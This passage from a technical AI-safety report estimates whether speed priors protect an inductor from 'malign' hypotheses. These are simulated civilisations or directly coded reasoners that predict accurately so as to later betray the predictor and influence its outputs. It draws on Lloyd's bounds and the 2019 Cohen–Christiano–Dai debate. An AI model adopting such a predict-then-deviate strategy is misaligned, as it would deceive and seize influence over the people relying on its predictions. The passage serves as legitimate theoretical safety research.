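3. running it while they learn their own physics, and so discover how short a program could compute it
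4. modelling other universes closely enough to find inductors and copy their observations
5. writing those observations to a place that a short program would read

The agents' brains, laboratories and computers are part of their universe, so the program computes them by computing the physics. The last four kinds of work therefore increase the speed prior's penalty only if they make the program run its universe for longer or require a larger universe.

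### Lloyd's estimate in bits

Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how many elementary operations our universe can have performed since it began. Lloyd starts from a theorem of Margolus and Levitin, which limits how many times a second a physical system can move from one state to a fully distinguishable one. The limit is proportional to the system's energy. The matter within our cosmic horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us, has enough energy for about 10^102 such changes a second. Over some 10^10 years, this comes to about 10^120 operations. Lloyd also writes the total as

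(t / t_P)²

where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds. The total grows with the square of the age because more matter comes within the horizon as the universe gets older. The same matter could store about 10^90 bits.

These numbers are upper limits on the computing that all the matter in the universe could have done so far, and lower limits on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe.

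Lloyd does not discuss priors, so the conversions into bits from here on are this report's own. They assume that the agents' universe is about as large and as old as ours, and that the reference machine needs one step for each of Lloyd's operations. The penalty for simulating the whole history is then log₂(10^120), or about 399 bits. Lloyd leaves out factors such as 2π, but even a hundredfold error in the number of operations would change the penalty by only about 7 bits.

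The penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so most of the later computation adds little to it. Suppose agents appear after 10 billion years and take 10 million more to spread through their galaxy. By Lloyd's formula, the number of operations grows by about 0.2 per cent, which adds 0.003 bits. If the agents then study physics for another 10 billion years, the universe doubles in age, the number of operations quadruples and the penalty rises by 2 bits. Even research that lasted a hundred million times the universe's present age would add only 53 bits, if the formula still held.

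Modelling other universes could take much more computation, because the agents' computers are inefficient compared with the physics they run on. Lloyd estimates that an ordinary computer in 2001 performed about 10^14 elementary logical operations a second. The physical limit for a kilogram of matter, which Schmidhuber also quotes, is about 10^51 a second. If such a computer weighs a kilogram, the program that simulates it computes about 10^37 operations for each one the agents can use. To simulate a universe like ours in full on these machines, the agents would need a universe that performs 10^157 operations, which the speed prior penalises by 522 bits. Better computers would reduce the penalty by 3.3 bits for every tenfold gain in efficiency. The agents might also need only a less detailed model, but Xu notes that they would need a very precise one if an inductor's behaviour depends on the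 exact details of its world's history.

The fifth kind of work adds little to the penalty, though the agents can no longer rely on a channel that starts extremely late. For the universal prior, Xu suggests starting at a busy beaver number, the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run, because such numbers are the largest that a short description can specify. Under a speed prior, the penalty for such a late start would be prohibitive. Waiting until step 10^(10^9), for example, would add 3.3 billion bits. But the agents can use a much earlier round number, such as a power of two. Waiting for the next power of two at most doubles the runtime, which adds at most one bit, and a program can specify an exponent of around 400 in perhaps 15 bits.

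| Work | Assumption | Charge so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics until agents evolve | 10^120 operations | 399 |
| Gaining control | 10 million years | 399 |
| Learning their physics | 10 billion years | 401 |
| Modelling other inductors | One full simulation of a universe like ours, on computers like those of 2001 | 522 |
| Writing to a channel | Wait for a step number that is a power of two | at most 523 |

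The total hardly changes from one row to the next unless the new row adds far more computation than all the earlier rows combined. Even a very generous upper limit on computation does not produce an enormous penalty. A commenter on Xu's essay imagined every atom in the universe performing one operation per Planck time until the universe runs down, about 10^110 years from now. The commenter estimated that this would take about 10^250 operations, which a speed prior converts into a penalty of 830 bits.

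The first commenter wanted a separate penalty for memory, which neither S_Kt nor S_Fast includes. If a prior added a penalty equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of bits stored, the penalty would be 299 bits for a simulation storing Lloyd's 10^90 bits and 33 bits for a program using about a gigabyte, or 10^10 bits. Memory would then widen the gap between them by 266 bits, which is substantial but smaller than the gap due to time.

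The main comparison below uses 399 bits for the universe simulator because the higher figures hold only if agents do the modelling in the most laborious way.

### How much shorter the simulator must be

Suppose the alternative is a direct predictor that takes 10^15 steps in total, or about 12 days at a billion steps a second. Its runtime penalty is 50 bits, 349 fewer than the simulator's. If the two fit the data equally well, the simulator must be 349 bits shorter to have the same weight under S_Kt. Filan and colleagues' form of S_Fast counts each bit of length twice, so the simulator would need to be only about 174 bits shorter under that prior.

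Xu estimates the anthropic update at 30 to 40 bits, far less than either figure. If a simulator led the direct predictor by 40 bits under the universal prior, its weight would be about 10^−93 of the predictor's under S_Kt and about 10^−81 under S_Fast. Both ratios are far below the one-billionth used earlier as an example of a safe share.

A 40-bit lead is enough only if the simulator finishes within 10^27 steps under S_Kt, or 10^39 under S_Fast. Lloyd estimates, erring on the high side, that all man-made computers together had performed about 10^31 operations by 2001. Under S_Kt, the simulator would have to compute the history of a universe, including the evolution of its agents and all their research, in about a ten-thousandth of that number of steps.

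By the earlier bound on slow programs, all programs that need at least 10^120 steps have a combined weight of at most about 2^−399 under S_Kt, however well their agents guess the right channel. A direct predictor that takes 10^15 steps therefore outweighs all of them together if it is shorter than 349 bits and predicts the data with certainty. If it is shorter than 319 bits, their combined weight is less than a billionth of its own.

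This is the best result for exclusion because it needs no assumptions about agents. But 349 bits is only 44 bytes, which is almost certainly too short for a program that predicts the output of a camera in a furnished room. For a longer predictor, the outcome depends on how much longer it is than the simulator.

Nobody knows the difference in length between the simulator and the direct predictor to within 349 bits, the size of the runtime gap. Xu guesses that the program that computes the agents' universe is between 10 and 1,000 bytes long, a range more than 20 times as wide as that gap. The length of the direct predictor is at least as uncertain. If its store of facts made it a million bits long, a simulator that needed 8,000 bits for its physics and 10,000 for everything else would be 982,000 bits shorter, and subtracting 349 bits from that advantage would make no practical difference.

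A direct predictor could learn many facts from the data instead of storing them. A short learning program would make poor predictions at first, and would lose weight with each one. If a simulator gains only a thousandth of a bit on the learning program per observation, it makes up 349 bits after 349,000 observations, and a camera could deliver that many in well under a second. The runtime gap therefore excludes the simulator for long only if some short, fast program predicts almost exactly as well, or if the simulator's advantage stops growing once that program has learned enough.

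### The rival's own runtime

One published figure is larger than the 349-bit runtime gap. In Christiano's invented example of two output channels, agents have a 400-bit lead (2^−600 against 2^−1000). A lead of that size over the direct predictor would exceed the gap by 51 bits under S_Kt. Under S_Fast it would count as 800 bits and exceed the gap by 451.

Christiano's numbers compare the agents with the intended model, not with a direct predictor, which doesn't simulate a universe. The intended model also has to compute billions of years of physics. If its universe takes as many steps to compute as the agents' universe, the runtime penalties cancel and the agents keep their full advantage.

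Xu's reply to the commenters, that a time penalty counts against every hypothesis, is therefore right about this rival but wrong about a fast direct predictor. The table below shows how much shorter a malign universe simulator's program must be to have the same weight as each kind of rival, assuming they predict equally well. The larger step count, 10^157, is for agents who simulate a universe like ours in full on computers like those of 2001.

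| Rival | Malign simulator takes 10^120 steps: S_Kt / S_Fast | Malign simulator takes 10^157 steps: S_Kt / S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Direct predictor, 10^15 steps | 349 / 174 bits | 472 / 236 bits |
| Direct predictor, 10^30 steps | 299 / 149 bits | 422 / 211 bits |
| Intended model, 10^120 steps | 0 / 0 bits | 123 / 61 bits |

The bottom row shows that a speed prior gives the intended model some protection if the agents have to run a copy of its universe inside their own, because their hypothesis then requires computing both universes instead of one. This protection is 123 bits, which is larger than the anthropic update, but it would only reduce the agents' lead from 400 bits to 277 under S_Kt, or from 800 to 677 under S_Fast. Agents with more efficient computers would lose less of their lead.

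The same handicap affects the comparison with Cohen's goal-free program. After the exchange with Christiano, that program was within roughly 20 bits of the agents under the universal prior. If both have to simulate the same universes in full, the goal-free program has an advantage under a speed prior, because it runs them directly on the reference machine, while the agents run them on computers that are themselves simulated. With 2001-era hardware, this would put the agents a further 123 bits behind. Agents who found a better method than running whole universes could reverse the result, since the goal-free program would have to contain such a method from the start or spend time searching for it.

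How much a speed prior protects against malign universe simulators depends mainly on whether a good direct predictor exists. If one is nearly as short and as accurate as the universe simulators, it outweighs both the honest and the malign ones. If every direct predictor is thousands of bits longer, the universe simulators still dominate the predictions, and the speed prior does little to favor the honest ones because it penalizes both kinds by mostly the same amount.

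### Quantum physics on a classical machine

The 399-bit penalty is realistic for a universe that runs on classical rules, such as a very large cellular automaton. It could also apply to a quantum universe if the reference machine were a quantum computer. Lloyd argues that quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical system whose parts interact locally. However, the overhead for particle physics was still an open question, and working out the overhead for gravity would require a complete quantum theory of gravity.

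Both speed priors use a classical Turing machine as the reference machine, and simulating our universe on one could take far more computation than if its physics were classical. A classical description of n particles, each with two possible states, takes n bits, one for each particle. A quantum description assigns a number to each of the 2^n combinations of states. Ten particles need 1,024 numbers, and three hundred need about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of bits Lloyd estimates all the matter in the universe could store.

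A program that simulates n such particles by updating every number in turn needs at least 2^n steps per update, so its runtime penalty is at least n bits. With 399 particles, a single update takes as many steps as simulating the entire history of the universe did under the earlier assumption. For a universe of 10^90 quantum bits, the penalty would be around 10^90 bits. No saving in program length could make up for this. A program that stores all the observations would have far more weight, since no camera will ever record anything close to 10^90 bits.

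This calculation assumes that the program follows the whole quantum state step by step. Many quantum systems have structure that allows shortcuts, and whether a shortcut exists for every system is a question in complexity theory. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer with access to random numbers can solve efficiently, and BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. If the two classes are equal, a classical computer can reproduce the results of any efficient quantum computation without an exponential slowdown. Most computer scientists expect them to differ.

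The forum post *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* turns this into an argument about our own world. In its thought experiment, someone repeatedly pauses a simulated world, computes some complicated quantum phenomenon with the fastest classical method, and then advances the world by one step. If BQP and BPP differ, the simulation becomes much slower. Inhabitants who think they are more likely to exist in worlds that a computer reaches early should therefore take their continued existence as evidence that BQP equals BPP. Our world contains the results of quantum experiments, so the same reasoning would apply to us if the right prior for universes penalized classical runtime.

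In remarks published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber predicts that universal quantum computers large enough to break cryptographic codes will not work well because they would need too many computational resources. A speed prior gives a low probability to universes in which such computers work well. If, as Schmidhuber proposes, a short pseudorandom generator produces the apparent randomness of quantum events, a program could compute a single history instead of every possible outcome. This would avoid exponential growth in computation only if the program could compute that history without tracking the full quantum state between events.

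Another way to avoid the penalty for computing time is to change the prior. *A computational complexity argument for many worlds* combines a speed prior with the self-indication assumption, which makes universes with more observers more likely, other things being equal. A universe that took 2^n times as much computing as another but contained 2^n times as many observers would then be just as likely as the faster one. This may be a reasonable way to ask which universe one lives in, but under S_Kt and S_Fast the number of observers a program simulates does not affect its weight.

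An inductor with either of these priors and a classical reference machine would therefore give almost no weight to a full quantum simulation of our world. This removes the intended model as a serious competitor, along with agents who copy our observations by simulating our quantum universe exactly, even if their own universe is classical and quick to simulate. But it does not remove agents in a classical universe who can predict the camera by some quicker method, because the prior penalizes them only for the computation that their own physics and that method require. With the intended model gone, only direct predictors and other fast approximations could outweigh these agents.

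A direct predictor would also have to guess the results of any large quantum computations in the observations that no fast classical method could find. It would lose one bit on each unpredictable yes-or-no answer, so a few hundred such answers would use up the 349-bit gap if some slower hypothesis predicted them correctly. But a hypothesis that computed the answers by brute force would lose one bit for each doubling of its runtime, so it would gain on the direct predictor only if the observations contained many answers for each doubling they required. Most ordinary cameras would not record enough answers for this to matter.

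### Finding the output channel

A universe simulator must also specify where in its universe to read the data, which it could do with an explicit address. Our universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, and light travels about 1.3 × 10^26 metres in that time. Locating a camera to within 10 centimetres in a cube of that width takes about 270 bits, and locating a moment to within a second takes another 59. The address is about 330 bits long, nearly as large as the gap in runtime between the universe simulator and the direct predictor. Specifying the three spatial coordinates and the time as precisely as the Planck scale allows would take about 810 bits.

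These addresses give every place and time within the horizon a distinct label, so they are longer than necessary for a place that is easy to describe. They also omit any correction for the camera's motion and the rule for turning its physical state into bits. Under S_Fast, a 330-bit address reduces the program's weight as much as doubling its runtime 660 times would.

The program could instead search for the right place by checking the result of every operation for some distinctive pattern as it runs the universe, and begin to print when it finds one. If each check takes one step, the search doubles the total runtime and adds one bit. If each takes 1,000 steps, the search adds about 10 bits, and even checks of a trillion steps would add only about 40. The program doesn't need to store the entire history, because it can check each state before it computes the next.

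A speed prior therefore penalizes a program only slightly for searching a history that it is computing anyway. The main penalty comes from the length of the description of what to search for. That description could specify a place where the data match the inductor's earlier observations, but it would then have to contain enough of those observations to rule out every other place. Picking one stream from 2^330 random ones takes about 330 bits of matching data, the same as an address, so a search saves bits only if the target has a shorter description.

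This helps simulated agents more than the intended model, because the agents can create an unusual pattern that a short program can find and put the data next to it. If a program could describe the agents' pattern in 50 bits but needed 330 to locate the camera, the agents would have a 280-bit advantage over the intended model. Checks that took 1,000 steps each would reduce that advantage by only 10 bits under S_Kt. These figures are invented, like Christiano's, but the speed prior leaves such an advantage almost intact because searching adds so few bits to the penalty for computing a universe.

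The channel also has to be fast enough. Xu points out that a program might read a cell of the Game of Life at every tick, while agents may be unable to change the cell that quickly. They could calculate all their predictions in advance and broadcast them later, or choose a slower channel if even that is impossible. Unlike the universal prior, a speed prior can penalize a slow channel. A million symbols at one per second take about 12 days, which adds practically nothing to the age of a universe like ours. At one symbol every billion years, they would take 10^15 years. By Lloyd's formula, this would multiply the number of operations by 10^10 and add 33 bits, about as much as the agents gain from the anthropic update.

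## Whether simulators can survive by using cheap approximations

A speed prior penalizes a universe simulator for two kinds of computation. The outer computation is the work the reference machine does to run the agents' universe until it produces useful output. The inner computation is the work the agents do, inside that universe, to predict what their target inductor will observe. In the earlier estimate, the penalty for the outer computation alone was 399 bits, and the total rose to 522 bits if the agents simulated the whole of a universe like ours on computers like those of 2001. Agents who use prediction methods that need less computation can therefore save at most 123 bits.

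The agents can avoid nearly all of the runtime penalty for their computation. Their computers are part of a universe that the program is running anyway, so their computation adds to the penalty only if it makes the universe run for longer. Suppose the agents turn a mass equal to the Sun's into one-kilogram computers like the one Lloyd described, which performed about 10^14 operations a second. Together, these computers perform about 2 × 10^44 operations a second, or 6 × 10^58 in 10 million years. By Lloyd's formula, those 10 million years add 0.003 bits to the penalty. A direct predictor that used as many steps would have a runtime penalty of 195 bits.

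### What the agents have to predict

The agents have to approximate. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe cannot, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone else using it. It therefore questions what it means for such beings to search for universes where someone uses the prior.

Speed priors are computable, but a similar limit applies to S_Fast. An inductor that runs FAST up to phase k spends about 2^k steps on that phase alone, while a hypothesis of 100 bits gets only 2^(k−100) steps. So no hypothesis that finishes in time to count can simulate the inductor's whole calculation step by step. The agents rarely need to do this, though. They want to match the inductor's observations, and when those observations depend on the inductor's earlier predictions, the agents can usually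 assume that the predictions were close to what then happened.

Even so, agents who don't simulate our whole history need another way to find out what a particular camera sees. Cohen suggested one in 2019, in a debate with Christiano and the researcher Wei Dai. If the agents' universe contains chance events, they can use these to draw a random sample from their best guess about the target's observations, and write the result on the channel. They then treat the sample as correct, because if it was wrong, the inductor has already eliminated their hypothesis and nothing they write afterwards matters. Each sample narrows down which world they are copying, which improves the next guess.

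This lets the agents learn about the target without receiving any data from it. They lose bits for having to guess correctly. If they consider ten rooms equally likely, for instance, having to guess the right one loses them 3.3 bits. A direct predictor that used the same method would lose the same amount. Under S_Fast the loss doubles for both.

The agents' predictions have to be about as good as their best rival's, since even a tiny deficit on each observation would soon outweigh the anthropic update. But the agents can use accurate methods even if these take much more computing. A direct predictor has to reduce its total surprise by at least one bit to justify each doubling of its runtime, whereas agents in a universe as large as ours can double their computing many times before the speed penalty changes noticeably.

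Choosing targets reduces the work further. Xu guesses in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the agents could ignore all but one target in 10^9 to 10^12, although finding out which ones to ignore would take some computing. Xu also considers whether they would bother, since they could use the same computing power for other things they value. The computing needed to work out how other universes use the prior is relatively fixed, and the agents can spread it over many universes. Some universes will also have much more computing power than others, and their inhabitants might find simpler universes easy to predict.

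Xu suggests that people could defend their inductor by letting very precise historical data determine which reference machine it uses. Agents with only an approximate model of our history could not work out which machine that was, so they would lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu estimates they gain by choosing inductors whose machine suits them. The defence fails if some agents can simulate precise histories easily, or if different civilisations coordinate.

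### Discovering an approximation instead of storing it

The 2019 debate was about whether agents could also gain an advantage over their rivals in program length. Cohen had proposed a design for an AI system that works with a human operator in a sealed room and predicts the results of its actions with the single most probable hypothesis. Its prior penalized runtime more steeply than S_Kt or S_Fast. It multiplied a hypothesis's weight by a constant below one for each step the hypothesis could use in an episode, so the penalty in bits grew in proportion to runtime rather than to its logarithm. The arguments about program length carry over to the milder priors, but the conclusions about slow hypotheses may not.

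Dai worried that, because of quantum physics, an exact simulation of our world might take exponential time on a classical machine. The most probable hypothesis might then be an alien reasoner that has invented fast classical methods for predicting the operator. Cohen answered by comparing a program that just runs the fast method with one that simulates aliens who decide to run the same method and later deviate from it. The second program does everything the first does and also simulates the aliens, so it must be slower.

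Dai agreed that getting an approximation from a simulated alien was slower, but thought the program might be shorter. Writing down a fast method for predicting a human being could take many bits, and specifying an alien with a reason to invent one could take fewer. Cohen bet that any efficient approximation to quantum dynamics would have a concise mathematical description. Dai doubted that a general approximation exists, and expected a collection of tricks for particular things such as human minds. Dai compared the problem to programming a robot stranded on a planet without technology to reach another star. The shortest program that succeeds is probably a general reasoner with some motive to travel, because a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be much longer.

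Christiano supposed that our physics takes n bits to specify and that a fast, reasonably accurate approximation takes N bits, where N is much larger than n because the approximation contains many special methods and rules of thumb. A hypothesis that stores the approximation needs all N bits, while agents who arrive at our physics need only n and can then deduce the approximation by reasoning.

Cohen first replied that this comparison is unfair, because agents who choose an approximation after studying physics have used evidence, and a speed prior also improves with evidence. In Cohen's view, the prior already contains every fast approximation, and scientists only search the same set more efficiently. Christiano answered that the agents can work out from the laws themselves how closely each approximation follows them, before seeing any observations, rather than checking which one fits the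 data. That seems right. An engineer can calculate the error of a simplified equation without building anything, but such a calculation has no effect on a prior that ranks programs by length and runtime unless some program in the prior performs it.

Cohen's second reply was that such programs exist and need no agents. If a hypothesis uses k steps per episode, then "the best approximation to this hypothesis that uses only log k steps" is a complete description, and only a small constant longer than the original hypothesis. "Best" here means that it adds the fewest bits of surprise on average when the original hypothesis is true. Finding this approximation takes a lot of computing, but only once. A variant that needs less computing would run a search and accept the first approximation within a set error. Either way, the program has roughly n bits rather than N.

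Christiano had already granted something close to this when he noted that a speed prior can specify the strategy "do science" in n bits plus a constant. He and Cohen disagreed about what such a strategy would be. Christiano thought that a brute-force search would have almost no weight under a speed prior, and that a good search procedure would probably be a goal-directed reasoner, or a "petri dish" in which such a reasoner eventually gains influence. He then asked Cohen for a concrete search procedure that no goal-directed reasoner beats on both length and speed. Cohen had an incomplete induction algorithm in mind, but mostly relied on the observation that the powerful algorithms people have found useful tend to have short descriptions, and a powerful heuristic search might have one too.

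After the thread ended, Christiano added a note that the discussion had depended on a misreading of Cohen's prior, which did not penalize the computation needed to produce a hypothesis's description and so allowed precomputed tables of predictions. Cohen thought that penalizing this computation would not change this part of the argument.

By then, Cohen had accepted that Dai was probably more or less right about length. Once agents also consider which worlds they can influence and which are worth influencing, a program that reproduces their predictions without the eventual deviation might be longer than the program that leads to the agents. Cohen had offered prizes for useful comments, and he gave the largest, $120, to Dai's point about the short description of simulated aliens. Christiano had conceded that runtime probably did rule out alien civilisations that take a lot of computation to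 simulate under Cohen's prior, but not simpler scientists.

### The same argument in bits

S_Kt and S_Fast are gentler on expensive civilisations. Let u be the length of the program for the agents' universe and its output channel, and assume that the inner cost is negligible. The totals under S_Kt are then

agents: u + n + 399

stored approximation that runs for 10^15 steps: N + 50

The agents have more weight if N exceeds u + n by more than 349 bits. If u is 1,000 bits and n is 2,000, an approximation longer than 3,349 bits has less weight than the agents. Under S_Fast, where each bit of length counts twice, the margin is 174 bits and the limit is about 3,174. Christiano's argument therefore succeeds against stored approximations even if the full outer computation is counted against the agents, provided N is much larger than n, though nobody in the debate estimated either number.

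Under S_Kt, a brute-force search for the approximation does no better than storing it. Trying every program of N bits multiplies the work by 2^N, so the search saves N bits of length but adds N bits of runtime penalty. Under S_Fast, the search's penalty is N bits smaller than that of storage, because N stored bits count as 2N. It is still too large if the approximation is long. When N is 10,000, brute force adds about 10,000 bits to the penalty, compared with 399 for running the agents' universe.

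A goal-free search that is much better than brute force would be a far stronger rival. If it has s bits and takes R steps, it outweighs the agents under S_Kt whenever

s + log₂ R < u + 399

because both programs have to specify our physics and n cancels. A search as short as the program for the agents' universe could take anything up to 10^120 steps. If it took 10^60 steps, it could be 199 bits longer than that program and still match the agents, or about 100 bits longer under S_Fast.

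Running a universe until it produces scientists is a very indirect way to search for good approximations. Most of the steps go into simulating stars, empty space and organisms that never predict anything. A simpler program could probably do the same job in fewer steps, which is the best reason to think that universe simulators lose under a speed prior. But that simpler program might not be harmless. Christiano asked whether the winning program would have goals, and Cohen's appeal to short, useful algorithms leaves that question open.

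### Simulations inside simulations

Schmidhuber's nested simulations also require inner computation, since observers run FAST inside a universe that FAST is already computing. Each level slows the simulations only by a constant factor if the number of steps needed to compute the observers' universe grows in proportion to its age.

The constant can be very large. For computers like those of 2001, it is about 10^37, or 123 bits. A simulation inside their simulation, on computers of the same kind, would add another 123 bits. The constant also depends on how the agents find their target. If they run FAST until it reaches a universe with 2,000 bits of physics, the search alone can multiply the work by about 2^2000. They therefore have to find the target by reasoning, as Christiano assumed, rather than by enumerating universes.

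Schmidhuber's condition also excludes some universes. By Lloyd's formula, the number of operations in our universe grows with the square of its age. If a computer of fixed size in such a universe runs for ten times as long, it does ten times as much work, but the program simulating the universe does a hundred times as much. For predictions that took much longer than the universe's previous history, the penalty would therefore be 6.6 bits for each tenfold increase in time, instead of 3.3. This problem doesn't arise in an automaton with a fixed number of cells, because its operations grow only in proportion to its age.

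Cohen's argument in the 2019 debate relied on the overhead of nested computing. Cohen was 97% confident that running an algorithm on a virtual machine at least doubles its runtime, and 75% confident that having to evolve life first causes an egregious slowdown. A logarithmic penalty grows by only one bit when the runtime doubles.

Christiano proposed a way to remove the overhead altogether. The program for the agents' universe could contain a defect, like a memory bug in ordinary software, that lets the inhabitants write instructions for the reference machine and have it execute them directly. The inhabitants' predictions would then run as fast as any direct predictor's, and the program would be barely longer. Dai pointed out that some universal machines don't allow this. A C program can interpret another C program that it receives as text, but C has no command for running that text at full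 speed. Christiano agreed, and added that a machine that runs arbitrary programs without much slowdown seems the natural choice for a speed prior, though it would be fine to give up that property for safety.

In Cohen's design, each hypothesis was a separate Turing machine with fixed rules, so its inhabitants could not add fast routines. Dai suggested that the hypothesis could include the most important routines from the start, and Christiano thought that the innermost part of a single loop would give almost all the savings. Cohen replied that each added routine makes the program longer. A program that included all of them would be an accurate predictor plus an instruction to deviate, which is longer than the predictor alone. Cohen asked for a specific loop that avoids this trade-off between speed and length, but nobody supplied one.

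This dispute matters little for agents in a universe like ours, because the computation they do inside it is already negligible. It matters much more if the universe is small.

### A cheaper universe

Even if agents predict using little computation, the universe they live in must still be simulated, and the 399-bit penalty for that remains. A program can reduce this penalty by computing less, but it usually needs extra instructions to do so. Under S_Kt, a shortcut that makes the run c times shorter is worthwhile if it adds fewer than log₂ c bits to the program. Under S_Fast, it must add fewer than half that many. Since the whole penalty is 399 bits, a shortcut can't be worthwhile if it takes more than 50 bytes to describe under S_Kt, or 25 bytes under S_Fast.

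The table applies this rule to several shortcuts. The planet has the mass of the Earth, and its step count is based on the physical limit of 10^51 operations per second per kilogram. The small automaton is hypothetical.

| What the program computes | Steps | Runtime penalty (bits) | Most extra length worth adding: S_Kt / S_Fast (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universe like ours, from the beginning | 10^120 | 399 | none |
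| The same universe, last 10,000 years only | 2 × 10^114 | 380 | 19 / 9 |
| One planet for 4.5 billion years | 9 × 10^92 | 309 | 90 / 45 |
| One planet, last 10,000 years only | 2 × 10^87 | 290 | 109 / 54 |
| A small automaton | 10^40 | 133 | 266 / 133 |

A program that starts 10,000 years before the agents' first useful output skips 99.9999% of a 10-billion-year history, but this reduces its speed penalty by only 19 bits. The program also has to describe a universe that already contains creatures close to developing science, instead of the universe's simple initial conditions. Even the smallest genomes of bacteria that can grow on their own hold about a million bits. A shorter description of a suitable creature may exist, but it would have to be extremely short to fit into 19 bits, or even into the 109 bits that a single planet allows.

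Starting with a lifeless planet is more promising. The agents can come from any planet, so the program could specify a temperature and a mixture of elements and let a pseudorandom generator place the atoms. The intended model can't use this shortcut, since it needs our Earth in particular. But 90 bits is about 11 bytes, and the program must also supply sunlight and specify what happens at the edge of the simulated region. The program could reduce the penalty further by tracking molecules instead of every operation physics allows, if it had a compact set of rules for chemistry.

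A universe with simpler laws, such as the Game of Life, could take far less computation to simulate than either. Xu mentions that in a related automaton called HighLife, a pattern of 12 cells copies itself. Evolution also needs copies that vary and still work, but this example suggests that the first stage, copying, doesn't require a vast universe.

The automaton still has little time if it must meet the earlier limits for a simulator with a 40-bit lead, which were 10^27 steps under S_Kt and 10^39 under S_Fast. A pattern in the Game of Life can spread by at most one cell per tick in each direction. If it spreads that fast from a small start, updating every cell in the growing square for t ticks takes about (4/3)t³ steps. The program could then run for about 900 million ticks under S_Kt and 9 trillion under S_Fast. Within that time, living things would have to evolve, discover their own physics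 and predict ours. Sparse patterns or faster update methods would allow more ticks, but nobody knows how many are needed.

Some starting patterns will produce agents much sooner than others, and a program can use extra bits to specify one of these. Suppose one pattern in a million leads to agents after a billionth of the usual number of steps. Specifying it takes about 20 bits and reduces the runtime penalty by 30 bits, a net gain of 10 under S_Kt. Under S_Fast, the 20 bits count as 40, so the result is a net loss of 10. S_Fast therefore favours universes with simple starting conditions that produce agents slowly, while S_Kt gives more weight to universes with specially selected starting conditions that produce agents sooner.

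Christiano's petri dish is the extreme case of this, an arena just large enough for a reasoner to emerge and gain influence. The overhead of computing inside the simulation matters again here. If the dish runs for 10^40 steps in total and its inhabitants' computers have the same overhead as ours, a factor of 10^37, they get about 1,000 operations, too few to be useful. The overhead could be far smaller in an automaton, whose cells are much closer to logic gates than atoms are. Direct access to the reference machine would remove it. Inhabitants who could write their own code for that machine might emerge after 10^40 steps and then run a 10^15-step predictor at full speed, for a total penalty of 133 bits. That is only 83 bits more than the penalty for a direct predictor, equivalent to about 10 bytes of program length under S_Kt.

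With that little computation, the agents need N to exceed u + n by only 83 bits, rather than 349. It is unknown whether any simulated world that small produces scientists, and the argument that one does assumes a reference machine that lets them leave it.

A program would not have to compute the outer universe if it could reason abstractly about the agents there. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives this as a reason to expect speed priors to fail. They penalise a hypothesis that spells out a large surrounding world, but abstract reasoning about such a world can be both compact and efficient. A reader objected that the program would still have to simulate the agents to know what they would send. That is right unless the program could work out what the agents want, and what message would serve them, from much less information than their full history.

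## Attackers that reason about the inductor without simulating a universe

Most of the runtime penalty in the earlier estimates comes from computing a universe in which agents can evolve. A program could skip that work by directly encoding a reasoner in the reference machine's language. If the reasoner predicts the data well in order to influence the inductor later, it is a compact attacker. A speed prior can penalize it only for the steps it spends reasoning.

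Wei Dai raised this possibility in the 2019 debate by asking which hypothesis would lead at different values of β, the constant by which Cohen's prior multiplied a hypothesis's weight for each step it could use. If β is close to zero, the prior penalises almost any computation too heavily, and the leading hypothesis outputs random bits. If β is close to one, runtime hardly matters, and a simulated civilisation could lead because its program is short. For some values in between, Dai expected the leader to be a general reasoner, coded directly for the machine and able to run any algorithm it chose at full speed.

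Christiano partly agreed. He expected a runtime penalty to exclude civilisations that take a lot of computation to simulate, but not simpler scientists. He thought a program simulating an alien who imitates our world need not be slower than one simulating our physics, and could be faster if the alien finds good shortcuts. Neither he nor Dai wrote down a program for one of these simpler scientists, so the length of such a program is unknown.

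### Predictor A against attacker B

Cohen answered with the same comparison as for simulated aliens. Any method an attacker uses to predict accurately is a program, A. The attacker, B, has to come up with A, run it and decide when to betray the inductor, so A is faster than B.

Cohen also gave a general reason to expect a gap. A universal machine needs more than one step to imitate each step of a specialised machine, and Cohen thought something similar holds for any system that can do many things. A reasoner that can use every method of prediction would then be slower at each method than a machine that uses only that one.

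B could still win by being shorter than A. In response, Cohen arranged attackers on a scale. At one end is a universe simulator, which is short but very slow. A directly coded reasoner is longer and faster, and one with some of A's subroutines built in is longer and faster still. At the other end is A plus an instruction to betray, which is longer than A and no faster. Cohen argued that attackers at the first end are too slow and those at the other too long, and saw no reason to expect an exception in the middle.

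This argument informally supported something that the formal work assumed. Cohen's 2019 post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which introduced the design, relied on a "Natural Prior Assumption" to rule out such attackers. The version published in February 2020 uses a different prior and does not make the assumption.

Dai had already suggested that A might be longer than a reasoner that invents it. Dai then added that a reasoner can keep improving its method, so it should eventually predict better than any fixed A, and the gain in accuracy could outweigh its slowness. Cohen answered that the whole sequence of improvements is also a computable procedure, and that one can call this procedure A.

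That answer is correct, but it changes A from a list of formulas into a general reasoner. A now has to keep discovering better ways to predict an unfamiliar world, with accurate prediction as its goal. The attacker's closest rival is then another reasoner with much the same code and a different goal, so which of the two is shorter depends on which goal takes less code to specify.

Xu's point about simulated agents also applies to a compact attacker, because a reasoner with almost any long-term goal has a reason to predict well first and a reason to stop later, and its program needs no separate instruction for either. Cohen held that "do science" must be shorter than "do science, then betray", which would follow if betrayal were an extra instruction. Suppose that the goal of accurate prediction takes 20 bits to specify, and that one in a thousand of the goals a random program might contain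 would benefit from influence over the inductor. The attackers together then lead the honest reasoner by about 10 bits. If accurate prediction takes only 5 bits to specify, the honest reasoner leads by 5. Christiano would add a few bits to the attackers' description length, because they also have to understand their situation. Nobody has estimated any of these numbers, and either side could easily have the lead.

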